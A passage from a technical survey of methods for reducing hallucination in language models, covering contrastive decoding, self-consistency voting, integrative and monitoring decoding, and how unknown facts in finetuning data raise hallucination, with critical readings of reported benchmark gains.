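|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 16% |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 84% |

Greedy decoding would answer Seattle, a familiar city with a high probability at every layer, but DoLa answers Olympia because Olympia's probability grew much more between the two layers it compares.

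Ratios are unreliable for rare tokens. A nonsense token with a probability of 0.001 in the final layer and 0.00001 in the early one has a ratio of 100 and would beat Olympia. DoLa therefore borrows a plausibility cut-off from the 2022 method and keeps only tokens for which

q_N(x) ≥ α · max_w q_N(w)

With α = 0.1, the paper's setting, a token needs at least a tenth of the top token's probability to pass the cut-off, which is 0.045 in the example. The cut-off also helps when both layers are sure of the next word. That word's ratio is then close to 1, so an unlikely alternative could overtake it without the cut-off.

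The cut-off limits what DoLa can correct, because once a token has more than about 91% of the probability, no other token passes and the contrast has no effect on the choice. DoLa therefore could not correct most of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues collected, which had an average token probability of at least 95%.

### What improved in the original tests

The paper's headline claim is a gain of 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. It refers to generated answers that a finetuned GPT-3 judged both truthful and informative. The same results include two figures that help to explain the gain:

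| LLaMA model | Truthful and informative | Truthful | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 26.9% → 40.8% | 30.4% → 42.1% | 2.9% → 0.6% |
| 13B | 32.4% → 44.6% | 38.8% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 2.1% |
| 33B | 31.7% → 49.1% | 62.5% → 56.4% | 38.1% → 8.2% |
| 65B | 34.8% → 49.2% | 50.2% → 54.3% | 19.1% → 4.8% |

With DoLa, the two smaller models gave more true answers. The 33-billion-parameter model had the largest gain, but mainly because it declined to answer less often, and its share of false answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6%. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, it declined to comment under greedy decoding, but with DoLa it claimed that red shoes make it harder to hide.

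When Chuang and colleagues subtracted LLaMA-7B's predictions from those of LLaMA-33B, truthfulness rose to 81.5%, but the model declined to answer 63% of the questions. They suspect it declined so often because the prompt offered "I have no comment" as a reply and the larger model follows instructions better. Subtraction amplifies any difference between the two models' predictions, including differences that come from instruction following as well as knowledge.

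DoLa adds only 1% to 8% to the time per token, but it made GPT-2 Medium, a model with 335 million parameters, less accurate. On the news text in FACTOR, a test in which the model picks the true continuation of a passage from four options, accuracy fell from 41% to 22%. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that a small model has learned too little for its layers to differ usefully.

### DoLa on ten models

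*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from several developers. OpenAI no longer offered the GPT-3 judge that scored generated answers, so the paper used the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and did not rerun the test behind the 12-to-17-point claim.

Da Silva and colleagues first found a problem with the original multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA. A model's score for an option is normally the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Chuang and colleagues had skipped the final conversion to probabilities and added up the raw contrast scores. These are positive, so a longer option gets a higher total, and in some questions the right option is the longest. Da Silva and colleagues could raise the scores by adding a constant to every logit, without contrasting any layers. The original paper discloses the shortcut in an appendix. On MC2,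 the share of probability that goes to true options, LLaMA-7B scored 40.6% with plain decoding, 63.8% with layer contrasting and the shortcut, and 52.2% with layer contrasting alone.

The table shows the corrected results on MC1, the share of questions on which the model ranks the best answer above all false ones.

| Model | Plain decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 |
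| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 |

This comparison favors DoLa, because each figure comes from whichever of several settings had the highest MC1 score. Llama 1 7B reached 0.32 only with the plausibility cut-off switched off, and scored 0.25 at α = 0.1. Chuang and colleagues also report 0.32, but with α = 0.1. Even in their original paper, DoLa changed the MC1 scores of the three larger LLaMA models by only −1.2 to +0.6 points.

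Da Silva and colleagues think DoLa fails because it relies on the false assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. They tracked the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers and found that both stay low, then rise sharply at the same layer. If the early layer in the Washington example gives both cities a probability of 0.01, the ratios are 45 for Seattle and 40 for Olympia, so the wrong answer stays ahead. This explanation is still a hypothesis. The researchers compared the models' architectures and found no feature that predicted where DoLa would fail.

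Later papers have run DoLa on generated answers as a baseline for their own methods. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, found that DoLa lowered the share of truthful and informative TruthfulQA answers from 44.4% to 39.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.7% to 34.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Mistral 7B it raised the share slightly, from 41.6% to 43.0%. People proposing a rival method have little reason to tune a baseline carefully, but these results fit those of Da Silva and colleagues. The models that DoLa has clearly helped are LLaMA, Pythia and MPT-7B, all released in the first half of 2023.

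### Subtracting the model without its document

Context-aware decoding, which Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at faithfulness. It runs the model twice for each token, once with the supplied document in the prompt and once without, and combines the two sets of logits:

z(x) = (1 + w) · z_with(x) − w · z_without(x)

The weight w controls how much the method amplifies the document's effect on the logits. For example, the company report from the first section shows a loss, but a model might be biased towards predicting profits. With the report in the prompt, the model might give "profit" a logit of 2.5 and "loss" 2.0. Without the report, the logits might be 2.5 and 0.5. Setting w = 0.5 then leaves "profit" at 2.5 and raises "loss" to 2.75, so "loss" becomes the more likely prediction.

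Chen, Wang and Hu (2026) tested the method on Qwen3-14B in *SFAD*. On TofuEval, a summarisation test, an automatic faithfulness score rose from 59.8 to 83.2. But on three question-answering tests, the share of exact answers fell, in one case from 53.9% to 41.4%. One likely reason is that the subtraction applies at full strength even when the model and the document already agree. AdaCAD, a later variant that adjusts the strength, scored 82.1% on that test. Both methods take at least twice as long as plain decoding, and both push the model towards the document even when the document is wrong.

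### Subtracting a model trained to hallucinate

Instead of looking for a worse prediction inside the model, developers can train a model to make one. Induce-then-contrast decoding finetunes a copy of a model on false answers, then subtracts the copy's predictions from the original's. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, argue that such a copy learns only the kinds of error in its training examples. Their method trains the bad copy on correct sentences and weakens the training on the words that carry the answer. If N is the set of those answer tokens, the printed loss simplifies to

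L = − Σ_(t not in N) log P(y_t) − α Σ_(t in N) log P(y_t)

where P(y_t) is the probability that the copy gives the correct token at position t, and α lies between 0 and 1. The copy thus learns to write a normal sentence around a fact that it has barely practised. During this training, the method also stops later tokens from drawing on the answer tokens, so that the damage doesn't spread to the rest of the sentence. The paper's description and its formula don't quite match. The text says that training rewards wrong tokens, whereas the formula only teaches the right ones less.

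When writing, DHI subtracts the bad copy's logits from those of the original model:

z(x) = z_original(x) − β · z_bad(x)

A plausibility cut-off like DoLa's applies here too. Guo and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B Chat. On TruthfulQA, MC1 was 37.6% with greedy decoding, 40.5% with induce-then-contrast and 41.9% with DHI. The last step is a difference of about 11 questions out of 817. They also measured biographies with FActScore and, helpfully, reported how much the model wrote:

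| Decoding | People it wrote about | Claims per biography | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 37.5% | 45.7 | 63.8% |
| DoLa | 40.7% | 48.7 | 61.3% |
| Induce-then-contrast | 36.1% | 46.6 | 66.3% |
| DHI | 41.2% | 49.9 | 68.1% |

Multiplying the averages gives roughly 34 supported claims per biography with DHI and 29 without it, with about 16 unsupported claims in both cases. The model became more precise by adding supported claims rather than by saying less, which makes this one of the better results for contrastive decoding. However, the result comes from a single small model released in 2023, and running a second model alongside the first roughly doubles the computation.

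### Changing the internal activations

Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2023, changes the numbers inside the model, called activations, instead of comparing two predictions. Developers record the model's activations on true and false answers, then train simple classifiers to find the parts of the model where the two kinds differ most. While the model writes, they shift the activations in those parts towards the "true" side. In the DoLa paper's comparison, this raised the share of LLaMA-7B's answers that were both truthful and informative from 26.9% to 43.5%, slightly more than DoLa did, but the classifiers were trained on TruthfulQA, the same benchmark used for the comparison. Guo and colleagues found no benefit on Llama 2 7B Chat, where MC1 fell from 37.6% to 37.0% and factual precision from 63.8% to 62.4%.

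DeLask, from Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, also edits the model's internal state. It starts from nearly the opposite premise to DoLa's. DoLa trusts what the late layers add, while DeLask treats some of them as the source of hallucinations. It measures how each layer changes the next-token prediction:

Δ_j = p_j − p_(j−1)

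It then compares the direction of this change with that of the previous one, using cosine similarity, which runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite). If the similarity c_j falls below a threshold, layer j is undoing the work of the layer before it, and DeLask blends the two layers' internal states h:

h_j ← a · h_j + (1 − a) · h_(j−1), with a = 1 / (1 + exp(−b · c_j))

The weight a should adapt to how sharply the layer reverses, but at the paper's best setting, b = 0.01, it stays between 0.497 and 0.5 for every negative value of c_j. In practice, DeLask therefore replaces each flagged layer's output with a plain average of two layers.

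The gains are small, at most about two points on any of nine tests. For Llama 3 8B, MC1 on TruthfulQA rose from 39.7% to 41.7% with the best of five thresholds that Li and colleagues tried on this test. The other four gave between 39.9% and 40.9%. DoLa again did poorly in the same experiments, scoring below plain decoding on all nine tests with this model.

### Two newer ways to use a contrast

DESCAPE, the method that Ryu and colleagues propose, damages the model on purpose. They switched off part of the computation in one block of layers after another, to find the block that mattered most for producing correct answers. For each candidate token, they then define

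δ(x) = log p(x) − log p_damaged(x)

where p_damaged is the prediction with that block disabled. DoLa would reward a high value of such a contrast without limit. Ryu and colleagues found that names and numbers had higher values than function words, but that hallucinated tokens produced extreme values more often than correct ones. Their score therefore rewards moderate values and penalises high ones:

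score(x) = log p(x) + 0.3 (if 0.5 ≤ δ < 3) − 0.5 · max(0, δ − 3)

One of their example questions is which northern European country has had the best school test results since 2015. The right answer is Estonia, but greedy decoding gives Finland. To use invented numbers, suppose Finland has a probability of 0.5 and a δ of 5, while Estonia has 0.2 and 2. Estonia then scores higher, at −1.31 compared with −1.69 for Finland. A small added network estimates δ from the model's internal state, which avoids running the model twice. DESCAPE also uses beam search, keeping five partial answers at once and returning the one with the best total score.

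Beam search is therefore the fairest baseline. On generated TruthfulQA answers, DESCAPE beat it by 3.6 points with Llama 3.1 8B, but by less than one point with Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Compared with greedy decoding, Llama's answers became more informative, but the share that were truthful fell from 62.9% to 62.0%. Llama's FActScore rose from 47.1 to 67.2, while the other two models gained less than a point. In a smaller test on 100 samples, turning on the reward and penalty raised the same Llama model's score by only 3.8 points. The estimated δ gave slightly better TruthfulQA results than the true δ on all three models, which casts doubt on whether the signal works for the reason given.

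SFAD, from Chen and colleagues, builds on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a large one checks them, so that the large model has to do less work. They first trained the small model by DPO on about 36,000 pairs of faithful and unfaithful answers. When it confidently disagrees with the large model, SFAD lets it step in:

z(x) = z_large(x) + λ · max(0, z_small(x) − z_large(x))

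Here λ rises from 0 towards 1 as the disagreement grows. At λ = 1, each token that is plausible under the small model gets the higher of the two logits. The small model's prediction is now the better informed one, at least about the document, and SFAD adds that model's advantage rather than subtracting anything.

The reported gains are very large. With a 1.7-billion-parameter drafter, Qwen3-14B's TofuEval faithfulness score rose from 59.8 to 87.5, close to that of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. But Chen and colleagues took a third of their training pairs from LLM-AggreFact, which includes material from TofuEval and two of the other tests. Their main comparison also omits a Qwen3-14B finetuned on the same pairs, which is the obvious alternative. On one long-answer test, word overlap with the reference answers rose from 17 to 41, so the model probably wrote quite different answers, perhaps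 shorter or copied more closely from the document.

| Method | Models tested | Extra training | Kind of test | Time compared with plain decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeLask | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | None | Mostly multiple choice | Not reported |
| DESCAPE | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | A small network | Generated text | 1.10 times |
| SFAD | Qwen3-14B with a 1.7B drafter | 36,000 answer pairs | Generated text | 0.78 to 0.85 times |

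The 2.48-times speed-up claimed in SFAD's abstract fits these timings only if it is measured against a slower method such as context-aware decoding. None of the three methods has results here on a model above 14 billion parameters. This is a serious gap because DoLa worked on the models its developers chose but later lowered the scores of two of the three models with 70 billion parameters or more.

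### Why users of closed models cannot apply these methods

DoLa and DeLask need the model's state after each layer, and DeLask and inference-time intervention also overwrite that state. DESCAPE must disable layers to train its small network, then read one of them while the model generates text. A service that returns only finished text doesn't allow this access, so outside users can apply these methods only to models whose weights they can download.

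Context-aware decoding needs less access to the model because it uses only the final logits of two ordinary runs. DHI and SFAD also use final logits, though they need a second model with the same vocabulary. Some services return the probabilities of a few top tokens, but that may not be enough. The token the method needs to promote can be missing from the worse-informed run's list because that run gives it a low probability. A company that operates a closed model could apply any of these methods itself.

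## Combining several sampled answers

In voting, the user asks a model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. This needs only finished answers, so it also works with closed models, unlike contrastive methods, which need access to a model's logits or layers. Voting should help because a model tends to give the same answer each time if it has learned the fact, and different answers if it hasn't.

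### Two votes with opposite results

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. A single sample is wrong 60% of the time. But in a vote among several samples, the wrong votes are split among six answers, and the right answer only needs more votes than the most common of them.

Now suppose the right answer still has a probability of 0.4, but a single misconception has the other 0.6. The table gives the chance that the right answer wins the vote, with ties settled at random.

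| Samples | Six wrong answers at 0.1 each | One misconception at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 60% | 32% |
| 15 | 86% | 21% |
| 40 | 99% | 10% |

As the number of samples grows, voting almost certainly selects the model's most probable answer, whether or not it is true. When Huang and colleagues resampled confident errors, the same wrong answer came back about seven times in ten, so a vote over many samples would almost certainly repeat it.

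If the answer is a single token, greedy decoding finds the same winner with one run. Voting has more to offer when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Greedy decoding then follows one chain of reasoning, and a single slip can spoil it, whereas a vote adds up all the chains that reach the same answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced voting for this purpose in 2022 and called it self-consistency. If y_i is the final answer of sample i, the method returns

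ŷ = argmax_y Σ_i 1[y_i = y]

where 1[y_i = y] is 1 if sample i gave the answer y and 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the best-known result: on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Arithmetic suits voting because correct calculations all lead to the same number, while slips lead to many different ones.

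### Voting on questions of fact

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested voting among up to 15 sampled answers from each of five reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models had no search tool and answered questions from SimpleQA and from FACTS Parametric, whose questions resemble search engine queries.

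Accuracy changed little. It stayed flat for o3-mini and rose by about one point on SimpleQA for GPT-5-mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gain on SimpleQA, four points, using 15 times the computation. But the share of false answers fell for all five models, by about 5 points for o3-mini, 8 for GPT-5-mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

To explain the drop, Zhao and colleagues looked at the questions on which a single sample gave a false answer but the 15-sample vote did not. The table shows how often the vote abstained on these questions. On the rest, it gave the right answer.

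| Model | SimpleQA | FACTS Parametric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 99% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 93% | 99% |

Voting mostly made the models decline more often, except for Gemini on the second test. This is probably because "I don't know" is always the same answer, while guesses differ. If a model declines in 30% of samples and names seven different dates in 10% each, "I don't know" wins the vote. All models except GPT-5-mini were also instructed to answer only when sure, which encouraged them to decline.

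Longer reasoning often had the opposite effect. GPT-5-mini's rate of false answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new false answers on that test were to questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what voting can do. Let A be the right answer to question c, R the answer that the procedure finally returns, and p̂ the trained model. Then

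I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. No procedure that only queries the model, however often, can reveal more about the right answer than the model already contains. If the model learned nothing about someone's birthday, a thousand samples leave all 365 dates equally likely. Voting can still help when the model has learned the fact but retrieves it unreliably.

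### When samples agree on the wrong answer

Voting helps the strongest models little because their sampled answers usually agree. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) took five samples for each of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, which tests reasoning more than factual recall. Frontier models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, and when they were wrong, they usually repeated the same wrong answer. Voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers, a gain of 1.7 percentage points. Small models gave the same answer all five times on only 35% to 45% of the questions, and voting raised their scores by 3.9 to 4.9 points. For one model with 7 billion parameters, voting corrected 98 wrong answers but replaced 58 right ones with wrong ones. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) likewise found that gains on modern models level off early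 and sometimes reverse as the number of samples grows.

Voting does worst on hard questions, where the right answer is less likely to be the model's most common one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models from two families on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for one family and 66% for the other, though one family already scored close to chance. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found the same split between easy and hard questions. Even in the 20% of runs with the most agreement, the consensus answer was right only 42% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

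Taking a vote among different models could avoid the problem if they made different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that on reasoning problems, choosing the most common answer among independently trained models can beat process reward models, which are trained to grade a solution step by step. It predicts that success depends above all on how weakly the models' errors are correlated. However, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

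Agreement seems more useful for deciding whether to answer than for choosing the answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran AI agents several times on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. A three-run vote raised accuracy by at most two points. When the agents answered only if all three runs agreed, three of the four models got 87% to 88% of their attempts right, 6 to 14 points more than when they answered every question. But they attempted only 54% to 62% of the questions, so they answered about half of all questions correctly, down from roughly three quarters or more.

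### Choosing among longer answers

Two sampled biographies of the same person almost never match word for word, so majority voting doesn't work on them. Universal self-consistency, which Xinyun Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, puts all the samples into one prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent one. Cheng, Liang and colleagues tested it in *Integrative Decoding* (2024) on six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, it raised the share of truthful answers by 1.7 to 3.4 points for five models and lowered it by 4.4 points for Llama 2. On LongFact, which asks for detailed descriptions that often run to more than a thousand tokens, factual precision fell slightly for all six. The models tended to pick whichever sample came first in the prompt. The method also has to choose a whole answer, including any errors in it.

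Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, choose one sentence at a time instead. The model drafts five versions of the next sentence, the software keeps the one that shares most with the others, and the model continues from there. The score of a draft i with m_i tokens is

score(i) = (1/m_i) Σ_j Σ_k 1[token j of draft i appears in draft k]

With five drafts, a date that appears in all of them adds 5 to the sum, and a date that appears in only one adds 1.

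The tests used news summaries, so they measured faithfulness to an article rather than knowledge of the world. With Llama 2 13B, an automatic faithfulness score rose from 0.447 with greedy decoding to 0.619 on one set of articles, and from 0.356 to 0.522 on another. The paper's main reported gain of 30% is relative. Having the model build on the sentences already chosen contributed to the improvement. When the model instead drafted five complete summaries and the software then picked sentences from them, the score on the first set reached only 0.510.

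Human raters saw a smaller benefit. They found no error in 74.7% of sentences on the first set, compared with 69.0% for beam search, and in 74.1% on the second set, compared with 73.9%. The scoring rule may also favour vague sentences, because common words appear in every draft. Word overlap with the reference summaries hardly changed, which suggests the summaries lost little content.

### Integrative decoding

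The method that Cheng and colleagues propose writes a new answer and lets every sample influence each token:

1. Sample k answers r_1, …, r_k to the prompt x, for example at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Build k new inputs. Input j contains the prompt, the sampled answer r_j, an instruction to answer again, and the prompt once more.
3. Run the model on all k inputs in parallel to get k predictions for the next token.
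4. Add up the log-probabilities that the k predictions give each token, and choose the token with the highest total.
5. Append that token to all k inputs and return to step 3 until the answer ends.

In symbols, the token at position t is

y_t = argmax_y Σ_j log p(y | x, r_j, x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Suppose the first two of three samples give 1961 as a birth year and the third gives 1962. As a made-up illustration, the first two inputs might each give "1961" a probability of 0.9 and "1962" a probability of 0.05, while the third gives them 0.2 and 0.75. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so "1961" is chosen, with a product of 0.162 against about 0.002 for "1962". The samples can be worded differently, because each input only makes the model more likely to generate text consistent with the answer it contains.

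The paper's headline gains over greedy decoding are 11.2 percentage points on TruthfulQA, 15.4 on Biographies and 8.5 on LongFact. Each figure is the largest gain among the six models on that benchmark.

| Test | Measure | Largest gain | Smallest gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthful × informative | 11.2 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Biographies | Share of listed achievements that are correct | 15.4 | 1.1 | 8.3 |
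| LongFact | Combined score for precision and number of true facts | 8.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

The answers contained more correct facts, so these gains did not come from saying less. On Biographies, where the task is to list five achievements of a computer scientist, Llama 3 8B went from 1.28 correct achievements per person to 2.00, though most of what it listed was still wrong. On LongFact, precision rose by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, and most of the gain came from stating more true facts. Gemma 2 9B, the model with the largest gain, went from roughly 75 true facts per answer to 89. However, GPT-4 judged the LongFact claims without a reference text, so errors in its own knowledge could have let false claims pass.

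On Biographies, each doubling of the number of samples added about the same improvement, up to the 16 samples tested. Universal self-consistency did not improve steadily with more samples. Gains also tended to be larger in bigger models, in tests on Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Chang, Cao and Lin (2025) got much worse results when they ran integrative decoding as a baseline in *Monitoring Decoding*. It scored below greedy decoding in ten of twelve comparisons across three models and four tests. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 8B lost 1.5 points, where Cheng and colleagues had found their largest gain. The rerun used only four samples and, like other baselines, may have been poorly tuned. But Cheng and colleagues saw clear gains on Biographies with four samples, so the disagreement needs an independent test. The models in both papers date from 2023 and 2024.

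### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Chang, Cao and Lin propose monitoring decoding, which resamples only the suspicious parts of an answer. A larger model from the same family acts as the monitor; for example, Llama 3 70B monitors Llama 3 8B.

1. The small model writes three tokens.
2. The monitor scores them by Σ_s w_s · p_large(y_s) / p_small(y_s), where the weights w_s are larger for earlier tokens. A low score means that the small model is much surer of its words than the large one.
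3. If the score is high enough, the tokens stay and the small model continues.
4. If not, the software goes back and tries the small model's two most probable tokens at each of the three positions. It keeps the two best-scoring paths at each step and finally the best one.

The method rewrote 10% to 39% of tokens, depending on the model and the test. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the share of correct answers rose from 72.4% to 80.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 54.0% to 64.6% for Gemma 2 2B. The paper's introduction lists relative gains, so the "15.4%" gain on TruthfulQA for Llama 2 7B is a rise in truthful answers from 38.2% to 44.1%. The share of informative answers hardly changed, so this rise did not come from the model declining to answer more often.

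The limit that Zhao and colleagues proved does not apply here, because the monitor adds knowledge that the small model lacks. But the paper's main comparison does not include the monitor on its own. Anyone who can run this 70-billion-parameter model on every token could also use it to answer the questions directly, and it might well do better.

### What the extra samples cost

Voting over k samples takes k times as many tokens as generating a single answer. The samples can run in parallel, so the delay may grow little even though the cost grows in proportion to k. Integrative decoding needs about 2k times as many token predictions as a single answer, or about 32 times as many with 16 samples, because it first generates k answers and then runs k inputs for every token of the final one. The second stage can't start until the first has finished.

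Two papers measured the time per token of the final answer as a multiple of greedy decoding:

| Method | Cheng and colleagues: Llama 3 8B, 4 samples | Chang, Cao and Lin: Llama 2 7B, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Universal self-consistency | 9.1 times | 12.3 times |
| Integrative decoding | 11.0 times | 9.2 times |
| Monitoring decoding | Not tested | 5.7 times |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the first test processed 64 questions at once and the second processed them one at a time. The figure for monitoring decoding is also uncertain, because the throughput in the same table implies a slowdown of only 2.7 times. Developers can avoid generating extra samples for every question by using agreement between samples as a training signal.

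## How supervised finetuning data raises or lowers hallucination

Supervised finetuning can change both the facts a model has stored and how it tends to answer, while decoding methods and voting leave these unchanged.

Supervised finetuning can teach a model to hallucinate when the training answers contain facts the base model does not know, as John Schulman and others had suggested by 2023. Suppose a training example asks when a little-known chemist was born and gives the answer "3 May 1921". If the base model already favours that date, the example mostly teaches it the form of the answer. If the date is new to the model, training can make "3 May 1921" more probable by getting the model to memorise it, or by making the model more likely to give some specific date after any name, including the names of people whose birth dates it does not know.

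### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

To test the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first had to find out which facts a model knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, and EntityQuestions, a set of short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as "Where is Benedict located?" They asked the model each question using ten prompts, each with four different solved examples. For each prompt, they took the greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5.

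| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not used | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not used | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The "unknown" label seems sound, since none of the finetuned models later got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

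The researchers then built training sets of 6,142 questions that differed only in their share of unknown facts, and trained a copy of the model on each for 50 epochs (passes through the data). The test questions covered other facts, and the models answered all of them. Lower accuracy therefore meant a model was giving wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly from what it already knew.

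Accuracy fell by up to 14 points as the share of unknown facts rose. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. When half the training examples were unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% at that point and 38.8% after 50 epochs.

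Early stopping helped because it ended training before the model had memorised most of the unknown facts. Deleting the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference at the early stopping point, but a large difference after 50 epochs. The unknown examples therefore did little harm until the model learned them. Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well on a mixture of many tasks, because each task can have a different best stopping point.

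They summarised the pattern with a linear regression, in which each fraction is a share of the whole training set:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned)

In the half-and-half set, learning every unknown example should lower accuracy by half of 8.3 points, or about four, which is close to the measured drop. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were missing from the training set, though the coefficients there were less than half as large. For example, training on where places are located could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

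Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one category at a time:

| Training facts | All questions, early stop | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known questions, early stop | Highly known questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

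After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model missed nearly half of the questions it had previously answered correctly every time. "Maybe known" facts made better training data than the facts the model knew most firmly. Training on them raised accuracy on other "maybe known" questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts. Filtering the data down to highly known facts therefore leaves the model less able to recall what it knows less firmly.

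### Falling back on the unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at questions the model couldn't answer in the first place. They reasoned that when a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, it can still reduce its training loss with a single "blind guess" that fits all of them as well as possible:

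P_unf = argmin_P Σ_(i unfamiliar) L(P, s_i)

Here s_i is the training answer to question i and L is the loss. In supervised finetuning, the best blind guess is the mix of answers in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this mix whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

One experiment tested the prediction by finetuning two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, each with a different training set. In the first set, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, half were B and half were C. Both models tended to predict the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread, and the second's moved towards B and C.

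Kang and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar examples in finetuning data control a model's fallback answer to unfamiliar questions. They replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions in the training data with "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. A control model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, declined about equally often whether or not a question was familiar. The first model's selective declining therefore came from putting the labels on unfamiliar questions.

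Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on their half-and-half set. At the early stopping point, the model attempted 58.7% of questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. Further training no longer lowered accuracy on attempted questions.

### Newer models and more realistic data

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on other highly known facts peaked at 93% and ended at 78%, while a copy trained only on known facts ended at 96%. That gap was about 18 points, compared with 11 or 12 in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Those larger models lost more accuracy, 18 to 19 points, on "maybe known" facts.

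The effect was much smaller on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers. Kaplan and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on 229 facts it had known well. Accuracy rose from 82% to 87% over three epochs, then fell to 80% after five, only about six questions below the starting point.

The overall share of unknown facts also matters less than the founding experiment by Gekhman and colleagues suggests. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with four attributes, such as a university and a year of birth, and taught a model some of them before finetuning. When all the finetuning examples about one attribute were unknown, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. A few unknown examples did serious harm when they were the only examples of their kind,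 but little harm when mixed with many known ones of the same kind. Gekhman and colleagues could not have detected this difference because they kept the share of unknown facts equal across question types. Dang and colleagues also found that adding a small amount of known material late in training undid much of the damage.

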